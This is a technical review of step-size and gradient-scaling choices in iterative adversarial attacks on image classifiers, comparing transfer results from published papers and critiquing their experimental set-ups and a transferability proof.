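Zhang and colleagues' results at twenty steps of 4 can be roughly compared with those of Tao and colleagues, who used the same surrogate architecture, loss and budget. The networks may have different trained weights, and Zhang and colleagues' VGG-16 is a variant with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. The table gives transfer success in per cent.

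| Source | Steps | Total step length | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | MobileNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 2 of 8 | 1 | 37.1 | – | – |
| Tao and colleagues | 10 of 1.6 | 1 | 18.5 | 36.3 | 34.1 |
| Tao and colleagues | 20 of 0.8 | 1 | 15.5 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 of 4 | 5 | 34.8 | 76.4 | 77.3 |

Two of the attacks used twenty gradients each, and the one with steps five times as long fooled Inception v3 more than twice as often, so using many gradients can't be the main reason for the 15.5%. Total step length probably isn't all that matters either, because twenty steps of 4 did no better on Inception v3 than two steps of 8, even though their total length was five times as great.

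When the steps add up to more than the budget, an attack can move a pixel further in a direction that the gradients favour only slightly. Suppose a pixel's gradient points upwards in a random 60% of iterations and downwards in the rest. Under the default rule, with a budget of 16, the pixel ends on average 3.2 above its original value, whatever $T$ is. With steps of 4, it can keep rising after downward steps until projection stops it at 16, and in a long attack it averages about 9 above the original.

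Zhang and colleagues found that transfer success correlated strongly with the L2 norm of the perturbation, its straight-line length. They also point out that length can't be the only factor. FGSM already produces nearly the longest perturbation that the budget allows, so I-FGSM could never beat it if only length mattered.

### One hundred steps of 1

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that also tests overfitting, although they designed it for a different purpose. At a budget of 15, they ran I-FGSM for 100 steps of 1, a total step length of 6.7 times the budget, on each of five ImageNet classifiers and tested the images on the other four. The hundred-step attack transferred better than FGSM in 14 of the 20 pairs of source and target models. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, for example, it succeeded on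 50.1% of images, compared with 34.4% for FGSM.

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), Xie, Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack, I-FGSM, for far fewer iterations, and it transferred less well than FGSM in all 24 pairs of surrogate and victim. They also used steps of 1 and a budget of 15, but set the number of iterations by Kurakin and colleagues' old rule of thumb, which gives 18 or 19. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, FGSM succeeded on 23.5% of images and I-FGSM on 14.8%. Xie and colleagues also attributed the gap to overfitting, but if 19 steps were already too many, 100 should have been worse. The two papers used different networks, so the comparison is not clean, but it points clearly to the shorter run moving the image too little.

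Five of the six pairs in which the hundred-step attack lost had a VGG network as surrogate and a ResNet or DenseNet as victim. Between the two VGG networks, the same attack succeeded on more than 90% of images, compared with 54.2% and 62.2% for FGSM. Extra iterations evidently helped a great deal when the victim resembled the surrogate and could do slight harm when it didn't, which is consistent with overfitting to a family of networks.

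Xie and colleagues varied $T$ and $\alpha$ in their input-diversity paper. Their attack, DI-FGSM, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. The surrogate was an ensemble of six networks whose outputs the attacker averages, and the victim was a seventh network. They kept the step size at 1 and raised the number of iterations from 15 to 31, which increased the total step length from 1 to about 2.1 times the perturbation limit. Both white-box and transfer success rose throughout. The same happened with momentum, except that the extra iterations did not raise success against victims trained to resist adversarial examples.

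They then varied the step size with $T = \epsilon/\alpha$, so that the total stayed at 1. This is the default rule, under which plain I-FGSM had lost more than half of its transfer success in Tao and colleagues' test. Here, shorter steps did not change how well DI-FGSM transferred, and the version with momentum transferred better. Momentum steadies the gradient signs, so it should reduce the loss from reversals. The result without momentum is harder to explain by movement alone, because random resizing should make the signs less steady. Overfitting explains it better, because gradients averaged over six networks and many random versions of the image contain fewer quirks to fit.

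### Targeted attacks need longer steps

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and this transfers to other models much less easily than an arbitrary error. Wu and colleagues varied the step size and the number of iterations for targeted attacks at a budget of 20. They made the adversarial images on three ensembles of two to five networks and tested them on ResNet-152 and a VGG-16. They counted a success when the chosen class was among the tested network's top five predictions.

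The best step size was about 15, three quarters of the budget. At a step size of 5, many iterations gave worse results than few, but at large step sizes more iterations helped.

Too little movement is unlikely to explain the result at a step of 5, since four such steps can take a pixel to the edge of the budget and longer runs had steps to spare. Wu and colleagues suggest that short steps let the attack settle into a solution specific to the surrogates, while long ones keep it exploring. This is plausible because, with a step of 15 and a budget of 20, a pixel at the upper edge drops to 5 after one downward step, to $-10$ after two and to the lower edge after three. Three gradients in a row can therefore cancel the effect of all earlier steps on a pixel, which keeps the image from settling for long.

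They used twenty steps of 15 for their main targeted tests, a total step length of 15. With four networks as the surrogate, the plain iterative attack put the chosen class in ResNet-152's top five for 50.4% of images and in first place for 30.3%. They say they don't fully understand why such long steps work. For untargeted attacks, they used much shorter steps.

### Victims trained on adversarial examples

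The best fixed step also depends on how the victim was trained. A common defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data. Two papers from 2021 tested the same attacks on ordinary victims and on networks trained this way, using an ordinary network as the surrogate.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021; not the group that wrote the input-diversity paper) tried ten step sizes from 1.6 to 16 in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*. They attacked Inception v3 at a budget of $\epsilon = 16$, combining momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, and ran most attacks for 50 iterations. They write the step size as $\alpha = \epsilon/\eta$ and the number of iterations as $T = \sigma\eta$, so $\sigma$ is the total step length divided by the budget.

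On three undefended victim models, long steps did better than short ones, and going from 10 to 50 iterations raised success by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the ten step sizes. On three adversarially trained victim models, short steps did better, and success rose at first but then fell with more iterations.

The authors suggest that the losses of two ordinary networks have similar shapes, so even a crude search on one finds a point that works on the other, while a defended network resembles the surrogate less and needs a more careful search. They explain the later fall as overfitting, and one result supports this. When they set a random tenth of the pixels to zero before computing each gradient, the fall disappeared, and success on the defended victims was 15.5 points higher at 200 iterations than at 10. Zeroing pixels changes the gradients but not the size or number of steps,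 which suggests that the steps alone did not cause the fall.

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found a similar split with a different attack, which sums the gradient signs from 30 noisy copies of the image and then applies momentum. They used four surrogates in turn, with a budget of 16 and 16 iterations. As they reduced the step size from 2 to 1, transfer to adversarially trained victims rose steadily, while transfer to ordinary victims stayed flat or dropped slightly.

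They also held the step size at 1.6 and raised the number of iterations from 5 to 22. Success rose steeply on all victim models up to about 10 iterations. After that, it levelled off or rose slightly on the ordinary models and fell slightly on the adversarially trained ones.

Both experiments change the total step length $L$. Cutting the step from 2 to 1 over 16 iterations lowers $L$ from 2 to 1, and running steps of 1.6 for 5 to 22 iterations raises it from 0.5 to 2.2. In both cases the attack did best on adversarially trained victims when $L$ was close to 1. The apparent advantage of short steps may therefore come from stopping when the pixels have moved just far enough to be able to reach the edge of the allowed range. Beyond that point, late gradients have more influence on the result, and the attack computes them when the surrogate is usually already wrong. These gradients may transfer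 worst to a defended network. Nobody has tested this directly, which would require varying $\alpha$ while keeping $L$ constant.

Averaging results over ordinary and defended victim models hides the differences between the two kinds. A step of 16 can have a higher or lower average than a step of 1.6, depending only on how many models of each kind the researcher chose.

Running a new method for more iterations than older ones can also exaggerate its advantage. In the 2021 paper, Xie and colleagues chose 50 steps of 1.6 for their own attacks but list 10 steps of 1.6 for the earlier attacks they compared them with. The version that sets pixels to zero beat the combined attack without this feature by an average of 15.4 points over six victim models. Part of that margin must come from the 40 extra iterations, because they also helped the older attack.

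### How far beyond the default to go

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give exact figures for one such choice in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*. Their attack is for vision transformers, classifiers that split an image into patches and compare them with one another. It strengthens the image's low and middle frequencies and weakens gradients that seem specific to the surrogate. With a budget of 8 and ten iterations, they varied a "step size constant" $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2. This is presumably a multiple of the default step of 0.8, in which case $\lambda$ equals the total step length. The table gives success rates in per cent. The average also includes ordinary convolutional networks, an older type of classifier such as ResNet and VGG.

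| $\lambda$ | Vision transformers | Adversarially trained convolutional networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.72 | 9.60 | 20.05 |
| 0.75 | 56.24 | 15.42 | 34.42 |
| 1.0 | 67.50 | 19.82 | 42.72 |
| 1.25 | 68.70 | 21.15 | 43.97 |
| 1.5 | 69.90 | 21.30 | 44.63 |
| 1.75 | 70.38 | 21.22 | 44.73 |
| 2.0 | 70.46 | 21.15 | 44.56 |

Gao and colleagues call 1.5 the best value, although the average is slightly higher at 1.75. The three largest values are within 0.2 points of one another, a difference far too small to rank them on 1,000 images. The results more fairly suggest that anything from about 1.25 to 2 works equally well and that the default is one or two points worse.

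The results in the table change fastest where $\lambda$ is below 1 and the attack can't use its whole budget. At $\lambda = 0.5$ no pixel can move by more than 4, so the budget is effectively 4 instead of 8. If $\lambda$ is instead the step size on the scale from 0 to 255, the total step length ranges from 0.6 to 2.5, and the conclusion hardly changes.

Transfer success varies much less across this plateau than in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where moving past the default roughly doubled it. This is probably because plain I-FGSM wastes many of its steps on reversals and so has a lot to gain from extra distance, while an attack that already smooths or filters its gradients wastes fewer. A step size tuned on plain I-FGSM may therefore be a poor guide for a more elaborate attack, and vice versa.

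### Misleading white-box tests

White-box success on an ordinary classifier is of little use for comparing step sizes, because it is often close to 100% already. In the input-diversity paper, I-FGSM fooled each of the four single surrogates on at least 97.9% of images, which left little room for improvement. The ensembles of six networks were harder to fool. DI-FGSM succeeded on between 87.7% and 93.2% of images, and Xie and colleagues found that smaller steps, with correspondingly more iterations, raised white-box success. Models trained to resist attacks are harder still, so the choice of step size matters most in robustness tests.

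Too short a total distance can even make PGD look weaker than FGSM. A linear model shows why. FGSM takes every pixel straight to the most damaging edge of its allowed range, whereas PGD's random start leaves half of them with more than $\epsilon$ to travel. If the steps add up to $L\epsilon$, with $L$ no greater than 2, a pixel's average movement in the right direction, measured from its original value, is

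$$\epsilon\left(1-\frac{(2-L)^2}{4}\right).$$

At the default total of 1 this is $0.75\,\epsilon$, so PGD achieves three quarters of the effect of FGSM. Raising $T$ doesn't help if $\alpha$ shrinks to match. Random restarts don't help much either, because an image has so many pixels that every random start gives almost the same average. The figure is 44% for a total of 0.5, 98% for the total of 1.75 in Mądry and colleagues' training attack, and 100% for totals of 2 or more.

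Real networks aren't linear, and PGD usually gains more from recomputing the gradient at each step than it loses in this way. But the closer a model is to linear within the budget, the less PGD gains from recomputing. A tester who copies I-FGSM's default and adds a random start could then record a lower success rate for PGD than for FGSM and take this as a sign that the model resists strong attacks.

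Steps can also be too long. When $\alpha$ is twice the budget, every step moves a pixel to one end of its allowed range, whatever its current value, apart from clipping at black and white. The attack can then never produce an intermediate value, even where the loss is highest in the middle of the range. More iterations don't help, because each one moves the pixel to one of the same two ends.

When an iterative attack does worse than FGSM on the surrogate, the step size $\alpha$ and the number of iterations $T$ are the first things to check. A simple test is to hold $\alpha$ constant and raise $T$ until white-box success stops improving, then repeat the test with $\alpha$ halved and $T$ doubled. If success rises further, the original step size was too large for that model.

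## Scaling the raw gradient by a fixed factor instead of taking its sign

A sign update moves a pixel that hardly affects the loss exactly as far as one that affects it strongly. Yuan and colleagues argue that this costs an attack success on both the surrogate and the victim. Their method, APAA, drops the sign and multiplies the gradient by a scaling factor $\gamma$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \gamma\,\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big).$$

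The simpler version of APAA uses the same $\gamma$ for every image and iteration, while the other uses a small network to compute it for each image. Attacks with the raw gradient are older than APAA. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a "fast gradient value" method that adds the gradient to the image in one step, with no limit on how far a pixel may move. APAA keeps the usual limit and applies the gradient over several iterations.

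Yuan and colleagues give the example of a two-pixel image, where the sign update can move in only eight directions (along the axes and the diagonals). Its path therefore bends away from the peak of the loss and ends short of it, while the scaled gradient moves almost straight toward the peak. From this, they expect APAA to succeed with fewer steps and smaller perturbations.

The shortage of directions is peculiar to tiny images, since $n$ pixel values allow $3^n-1$ of them. The angle between a gradient $g$ and its sign doesn't go away, however. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give its cosine as

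$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

If the entries of $g$ follow a bell curve, the angle between $g$ and $\operatorname{sign}(g)$ is about 37 degrees for an image of any size. The angle is wider if a few entries dominate.

### The best direction under a pixel limit

The gradient is the "exact" direction only in the sense that it raises the loss fastest per unit of straight-line distance. The budget instead limits the change to each pixel, and under that limit the sign of the gradient raises the loss fastest, as in the two-pixel example.

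Cheng and colleagues defend scaling the raw gradient with a first-order approximation, in which each step raises the loss by roughly the length of the step times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. Their update has the same Euclidean length as the sign update but points along the gradient, so the angle is zero. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, this raises the loss 25% more in a single unclipped step. Pixels with large gradients move further than $\alpha$, so they reach the edge of the perturbation budget sooner. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this clipping complicates the comparison, but argue that their method still performs better over the whole attack.

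Scaling the gradient isn't better than taking its sign in general. Suppose the gradient stays the same for ten steps of 1.6 with a budget of 16. The sign attack then ends at the most damaging perturbation the budget allows. With scaled gradient steps of the same overall length, a pixel doesn't reach the budget's limit if its gradient is smaller in magnitude than the root-mean-square value. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, this attack raises the loss only 86% as much as the sign attack. Any advantage of scaling must come from a gradient that changes during the attack, or from differences between the surrogate and the victim.

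For transfer, the victim's gradient matters more than the surrogate's. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested this with random resizing, which can raise or lower the agreement in sign between the two models' gradients. For all eight model pairs, transfer success changed in the same direction as this agreement, averaged over the attack. Scaling the raw gradient, which preserves the relative sizes of its entries, should therefore help if the two models agree mainly on the large entries. That is plausible, because a small difference between the models can easily flip the sign of a small entry. Even so, wasted movement does little harm under a per-pixel limit. To a first approximation, moving a pixel in a random direction has no average effect on the victim's loss, and it doesn't reduce how far the other pixels can move.

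### Results with a tuned factor

Yuan and colleagues searched for $\gamma$ on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one set of 1,000 ImageNet images, then ran the attacks on separate test images. They chose 8 for CIFAR-10 and either 0.4 or 0.8 for ImageNet, depending on the attack. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values are probably in different units. They don't name the models on which they measured success during the search.

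The table compares the original sign attacks with versions that use the tuned factor. All attacks run for ten iterations. The surrogate is RegNet on CIFAR-10 and Inception-ResNet v2 on ImageNet. Transfer success is the average over seven ordinary victim models on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Success rates are percentages, and the mean change per pixel is on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | White-box success, sign → factor | Transfer success, sign → factor | Mean change, sign → factor |
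|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM | 99.1 → 99.8 | 85.8 → 89.6 | 5.47 → 5.38 |
| CIFAR-10, random resizing | 98.0 → 99.4 | 88.8 → 92.9 | 5.54 → 5.31 |
| CIFAR-10, gradients averaged over dimmed copies | 98.1 → 99.4 | 91.5 → 95.2 | 5.61 → 5.34 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted MI-FGSM | 82.6 → 90.5 | 42.1 → 49.8 | 5.36 → 5.21 |
| ImageNet, TIM | 98.3 → 98.6 | 79.4 → 81.8 | 10.30 → 8.89 |
| ImageNet, gradients corrected by sampling nearby images | 98.5 → 99.5 | 83.5 → 87.0 | 10.03 → 9.51 |

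Success rose on every victim in these averages. On ResNet-18, for example, untargeted MI-FGSM went from 88.8% to 92.7%. The targeted attack gained most, probably because it had more room to improve. The gains varied against adversarially trained victims. With examples crafted on RegNet, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 21.0% to 23.3% on a defended DenseNet-121 and from 45.1% to 50.0% on a defended GoogLeNet.

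Yuan and colleagues also compared different numbers of iterations, using the dimmed-copies attack on two surrogates together. Eight fixed-factor steps did slightly better than ten sign steps on all eleven models they tested, and much better on three adversarially trained ones (31.5% against 23.9% on DenseNet-121). This supports their prediction that APAA needs fewer steps.

In the ImageNet comparison, the baseline that Yuan and colleagues label TIM is probably a stronger attack that combines TIM with other methods. They report a success rate of 86.5% from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured 44.0% for TIM without momentum and 81.2% for TIM combined with momentum, resizing and dimmed copies. Yuan and colleagues copied the success rates for another baseline, IR, from its original paper, so that comparison may mix two experimental set-ups.

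A fair comparison also depends on the step size $\alpha$ of the sign attacks. Yuan and colleagues don't report it, though they list the baselines' momentum, resizing probability and similar settings. The size of the perturbations suggests that they used the default, $\epsilon/T$. On CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM changed pixels by an average of 5.47 out of a possible 8, which is what ten steps of 0.8 produce if the average pixel takes 1.6 of its steps in the opposite direction to the rest. Much longer steps would have left most pixels at the limit and brought the average closer to 8.

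If so, Yuan and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ but left $\alpha$ at its default. Using steps longer than the default added one or two percentage points in Gao and colleagues' experiment and far more when Zhang and colleagues ran plain I-FGSM, so an untuned $\alpha$ could account for much of APAA's gain of two to four points on untargeted attacks. It probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because longer sign steps would normally enlarge the perturbation, and APAA made it smaller. An experiment that runs MI-FGSM with $\alpha$ tuned on the same validation images is missing.

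### How clipping brings back the sign

In the two-pixel image with gradient $(0.8,\ 0.1)$, suppose the gradient stays constant and the budget is 16. If the factors over all iterations add up to 20, the perturbation is $(16,\ 2)$, which points in the gradient's direction. If they add up to 80, projection limits the first pixel's change to 16, and the perturbation is $(16,\ 8)$, about 20 degrees away from the gradient. If they add up to 160, both pixels change by 16, and the perturbation is the same as FGSM's. A larger $\gamma$ therefore moves the perturbation from the gradient's direction towards that of its sign.

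The published averages suggest that APAA's finished perturbations are close to the sign end on CIFAR-10, as they were for TIM on ImageNet. By the formula for $\cos\theta$, the angle between the finished MI-FGSM perturbation and its own sign is about 21 degrees with either update. (This is a rough figure because it comes from averages over many images.)

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, counted the clipped pixels in attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, using a budget of 8 and tuning the step for each update. After seven iterations, 59.1% of pixels were at the edge of the budget with the raw gradient and 86.9% with the sign. The sizes of the gradient entries evidently affect the path of the attack, but projection erases most of those differences from the final image.

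### The proof that APAA transfers better

Yuan and colleagues also offer a proof of better transfer, based on interactions between changed pixels. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains a positive interaction as "1+1>2". If changing pixel $a$ alone adds 1 to the attack's score, changing pixel $b$ alone adds 1, and changing both adds 3, their interaction is the extra 1. The score is the model's output for the strongest wrong class minus its output for the true class. The full definition, the Shapley interaction index from game theory, averages this extra amount over the possible sets of other changed pixels.

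*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) reports that perturbations with less interaction transfer better. The proof is intended to show that APAA produces less interaction than MI-FGSM.

It leaves out clipping and normalisation and approximates the gradient near the clean image as $g + \delta H$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation so far and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. An entry $H_{ab}$ gives the rate at which the gradient at pixel $a$ changes as pixel $b$ changes. Adding up $m$ momentum steps gives

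$$\delta_m = c_m\gamma\, g + d_m\gamma^2\, gH,$$

where $c_m$ and $d_m$ depend only on the number of steps and the decay factor. For ten steps with $\mu=1$ they are 55 and 495. For small perturbations, the interaction between $a$ and $b$ is approximately $\delta_a H_{ab}\delta_b$. Substituting $\delta_m$, dropping terms with higher powers of $H$ and averaging over pairs of pixels gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,b}[I_{ab}] = A\gamma^2 + 2B\gamma^3,$$

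$$A = \mathbb{E}_{a,b}\big[c_m^2\, g_a g_b H_{ab}\big], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}_{a,b}\big[c_m d_m\, g_a H_{ab}\,(gH)_b\big].$$

Yuan and colleagues take $B \ge 0$ from the earlier work on interaction. They treat taking the sign as multiplying the gradient by a very large $\gamma$, since gradients are usually tiny. APAA's $\gamma$ is much smaller by comparison, which they say reduces interaction and therefore improves transfer.

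The conclusion doesn't follow from $B \ge 0$ alone, because it also depends on the sign of $A$. With $A=-6$ and $B=1$, the interaction is $-4$ at $\gamma=1$, $-8$ at $\gamma=2$ and 0 at $\gamma=3$, so doubling $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 lowers it. Yuan and colleagues don't establish the sign of $A$, which depends on how the loss curves. In their 2026 convergence theorem, Tao and colleagues assume a concave loss, which would make $A$ negative or zero if the average includes each pixel paired with itself.

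If $B$ is positive, the cubic term dominates for large enough $\gamma$, whatever the value of $A$. But the approximation breaks down at such values, because the terms that Yuan and colleagues dropped grow quickly with $\gamma$. With the ten-step values, the second term of $\delta_m$ is $9\gamma H$ times the first. They apply the formula to the sign attack, for which they say $\gamma$ is very large, so the formula is least reliable there.

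A sign update multiplies each gradient component by $\alpha/|g_i|$, which differs from pixel to pixel, so it isn't equivalent to a gradient step with one large $\gamma$. The momentum form of APAA also enlarges small gradients, because it divides them by their norm. If MI-FGSM had a far larger effective factor, its perturbations should be far larger than APAA's, but on CIFAR-10 the mean changes differ by less than 2%.

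Taken literally, the formula implies that the best attack barely changes the image. The interaction tends to zero as $\gamma$ does, and if $A$ is positive, it is lowest at $\gamma=0$, where the image doesn't change and no model errs. The original correlation avoids this problem because all the perturbations compared had the same L2 norm. It doesn't cover comparisons between small and large perturbations, and changing $\gamma$ in the proof makes such a comparison.

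Yuan and colleagues' direct measurement is better evidence. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, APAA's perturbations had clearly less interaction than MI-FGSM's. The difference in the perturbations' lengths would explain a reduction of only about 3%, since interaction grows roughly with the square of length. It is less clear whether lower interaction causes better transfer. The IR attack penalises interaction directly, but it transferred about as well as ordinary MI-FGSM in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

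### Matching the length of the sign step

The Fast Gradient Non-sign Method (FGNM) of Cheng and colleagues recomputes the scaling factor from the gradient at every iteration. The first of its two versions, FGNM-N, gives the step the same L2 length as the sign update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\|g\|_2}\; g\Big).$$

One variant needs no tuning beyond $\alpha$. The other, FGNM-K, divides the gradient by the $K$-th smallest absolute value among its entries. The pixel at that rank moves by exactly $\alpha$, and pixels with larger absolute gradients move further.

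Cheng and colleagues used the 2017 competition images, a perturbation budget of 16, and ten iterations with $\alpha=1.6$. The table shows transfer success in per cent, averaged over four surrogates, each tested on four ordinary and three adversarially trained victims. The dimmed-copies attack here does not use momentum.

| Attack | Ordinary victims: sign | FGNM-N | FGNM-K | Adversarially trained victims: sign | FGNM-N | FGNM-K |
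|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 37.5 | 46.5 | 10.5 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Dimmed copies | 52.0 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 21.5 | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 56.6 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 24.1 |

The FGNM-N results for I-FGSM are stronger evidence against taking the sign than APAA's results, because the FGNM-N and sign updates have the same length before clipping and neither has an extra setting to tune. The final perturbations may still differ in size. With the default step, a pixel that reverses direction during a sign attack can't reach the edge of the budget, whereas FGNM-N lets pixels with large gradients take longer steps and reach it despite a reversal. Some of FGNM-N's gain could therefore come from using more of the budget.

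Momentum removes FGNM-N's advantage on ordinary victim models, and the reason may be that it already prevents many of the reversals. Cheng and colleagues instead explain that accumulated gradients are so large that projection clips most pixels. This is less likely, because their formula rescales every vector to the same length, so the size of the accumulated gradient shouldn't matter.

Much of the additional gain from FGNM-K probably comes from step length. For ordinary victims, Cheng and colleagues chose $K=120{,}000$ out of 268,203 pixel values, so more than half of the values move further than 1.6 before clipping. If the gradient values follow a bell curve, the whole step is about 1.7 times as long as the sign step. For adversarially trained victims they chose $K=200{,}000$, which under the same assumption makes the step about 12% shorter than the sign step. The same pattern holds for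 fixed sign steps, where long steps worked better against ordinary victims and short steps worked better against defended ones.

They also chose $K$ by trying values at intervals of 500 on the same victim models they then reported results for, while leaving the sign attack's $\alpha$ at its default of 1.6. The comparison would have been fairer if they had tuned $\alpha$ on those models too.

### Compressing the differences between pixels

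The rescaling method of Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, is a compromise between the sign and the raw gradient. S-FGRM, as they call the full attack, keeps the order of the gradient entries by size but greatly reduces the differences between them:

$$\mathrm{rescale}(g) = c\;\mathrm{sign}(g)\odot\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log_2|g| - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

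The mean and standard deviation are those of $\log_2|g|$ over all pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attack then moves each pixel by $\alpha$ times the result. With the paper's choice of $c=2$, no pixel moves more than $2\alpha$ in one step and the average step is close to $\alpha$, so the total step length is about the same as in the sign attack.

Their example is the gradient $(0.8,\ 10^{-8})$. Its base-2 logarithms are $-0.32$ and $-26.58$, which standardise to $+1$ and $-1$. Applying $\sigma$ gives 0.73 and 0.27, and multiplying by 2 gives $(1.46,\ 0.54)$. Taking the sign would instead give $(1,\ 1)$.

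Two unequal numbers always standardise to $+1$ and $-1$, so the example is less informative than it looks. The gradient $(0.8,\ 0.7)$ also becomes $(1.46,\ 0.54)$, which matches its direction less well than the sign does. With hundreds of thousands of pixels, the output varies gradually with the size of the gradient, but it is still a heavily compressed version of the gradient.

An earlier version of the paper (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a different formula. Read literally, that formula gives the largest step to the pixel with the smallest gradient and omits the sign, so anyone implementing the method should use the 2023 formula.

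The full attack also averages 13 gradients per iteration, taken at the current image and at 12 random points around it, so its main results reflect both the averaging and the rescaling. When images made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, MI-FGSM succeeded on 44.3% and the full attack on 82.0%. Han and colleagues also tested the rescaling separately. Adding it to I-FGSM raised average transfer to ordinary victim models from 23.8% to 32.5%, a gain similar to that of FGNM-N. Adding it to an attack that already used momentum and three kinds of image transformation raised the average only from 81.9% to 84.4%.

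Results from the 2026 benchmark also suggest that most of the full rescaling attack's gain over MI-FGSM comes from the extra gradients. Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 53.9% for the full rescaling attack and 38.3% for MI-FGSM, a difference of 15.6 points, but two attacks that keep the sign and average several gradients reach 52.7% and 54.7%. An attack that replaces the sign with tanh, a smooth function, and uses a different form of momentum reached 36.3%, slightly less than MI-FGSM. The benchmark doesn't include APAA, FGNM or any other attack that uses the uncompressed gradient.

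On defended models, the choice of $c$ can determine whether rescaling the gradient works better than taking its sign. In the attack with momentum and transformations, Han and colleagues raised $c$ from 2 to 5, which makes the steps two and a half times as long. For adversarial examples made on Inception v3, success on Inception v4 rose from 86.2% to 87.2%, but success on an adversarially trained Inception v3 fell from 67.5% to 54.7%. The sign version achieved 64.7% on the adversarially trained model, which was worse than rescaling with $c=2$ but better than rescaling with any larger value they tried. They suggest that a larger $c$ causes more clipping.

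### Remembering what projection cuts off

Yang and colleagues agree that the sign discards useful information, but they blame projection for the failure of earlier attempts to do without it. Their Raw Gradient Descent (RGD) keeps a second, unclipped perturbation $h$ and clips only the copy that goes into the model:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \gamma\,\nabla_x J\big(x + \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon(h_t),\ y\big).$$

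Suppose the budget is 8 and strong gradients have pushed a pixel's unclipped value to 30. If the next step is $-10$, the unclipped value falls to 20 and the pixel stays at 8. An attack that clips at every step starts from 8 and drops to $-2$, because it has lost the record of how strongly earlier gradients favoured the upward direction. (The survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, gives a formula for RGD that clips at every step and so leaves out the feature that defines the method.)

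Yang and colleagues compared RGD with PGD and with a raw-gradient attack that clips at every step, which is the basic APAA update without momentum. They searched for the best step size for each attack, rather than using the default for PGD, the sign attack. The table gives success rates in per cent for ten-step attacks on a ResNet-50 surrogate at a budget of 8.

| Data and tested model | PGD with sign | Raw gradient, clipped every step | RGD |
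|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, surrogate | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 54.5 | 24.3 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained WideResNet-50 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-10, surrogate | 98.8 | 79.0 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained WideResNet-28 | 17.4 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

On ordinary victim models, removing the sign sharply reduced success, the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found. Normalisation probably explains much of the disagreement. The gradient of the usual classification loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the true class. It can therefore be thousands of times smaller for an image classified with 99.99% confidence than for one at 50%, so no single factor on the raw gradient suits both. The momentum form of APAA removes this difference by normalising each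 gradient first. The low white-box success of the clipped raw gradient on CIFAR-10 is consistent with some images having barely moved.

RGD doesn't normalise the gradient either, but it still works with a very large $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is large enough to push every pixel past the $\epsilon$ limit, the clipped perturbation becomes $\epsilon$ times the sign of the sum of all past gradients. RGD then works like a momentum attack that takes the sign at the end. PGD doesn't keep this sum, so RGD's better transfer may come more from accumulating gradients than from dropping the sign. A comparison with MI-FGSM would help separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues compared RGD's transfer only with that of the two versions of PGD.

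In white-box tests of adversarially trained models, using the raw gradient instead of its sign made little difference. After seven steps at a budget of 8, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 model used for the pixel counts was 43.19% under PGD, 44.54% under the clipped raw gradient and 42.88% under RGD. On the other models, RGD's lead over PGD was usually below one percentage point, and in a test at a budget of 16 it shrank as iterations increased to 20. Yang and colleagues attribute PGD's strength to the larger changes it makes in late steps, and cite a theorem they prove for a network with one hidden layer. The theorem only sets an upper limit on how much the loss can rise for a given change in the perturbation, so it doesn't show that a larger change produces a larger rise.

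These papers agree most on transfer to adversarially trained models. At a budget of 16 on ImageNet, even the clipped raw gradient beat the sign on the defended WideResNet-50, 19.1% to 15.0%, although it did far worse than the sign on DenseNet-121. FGNM-N likewise improved MI-FGSM on defended models but not on ordinary ones.

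## Choosing a scaling factor for each image

A fixed scaling factor has to work for images both close to a decision boundary and far from one. Yuan and colleagues argue that the best factor differs between images, so the second version of APAA uses a small neural network, the generator, to set it for each image. When they trained the generator with only one classifier, it produced factors that were "as high as possible". This could raise white-box success, but transfer to other models fell sharply.

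### How the generator works

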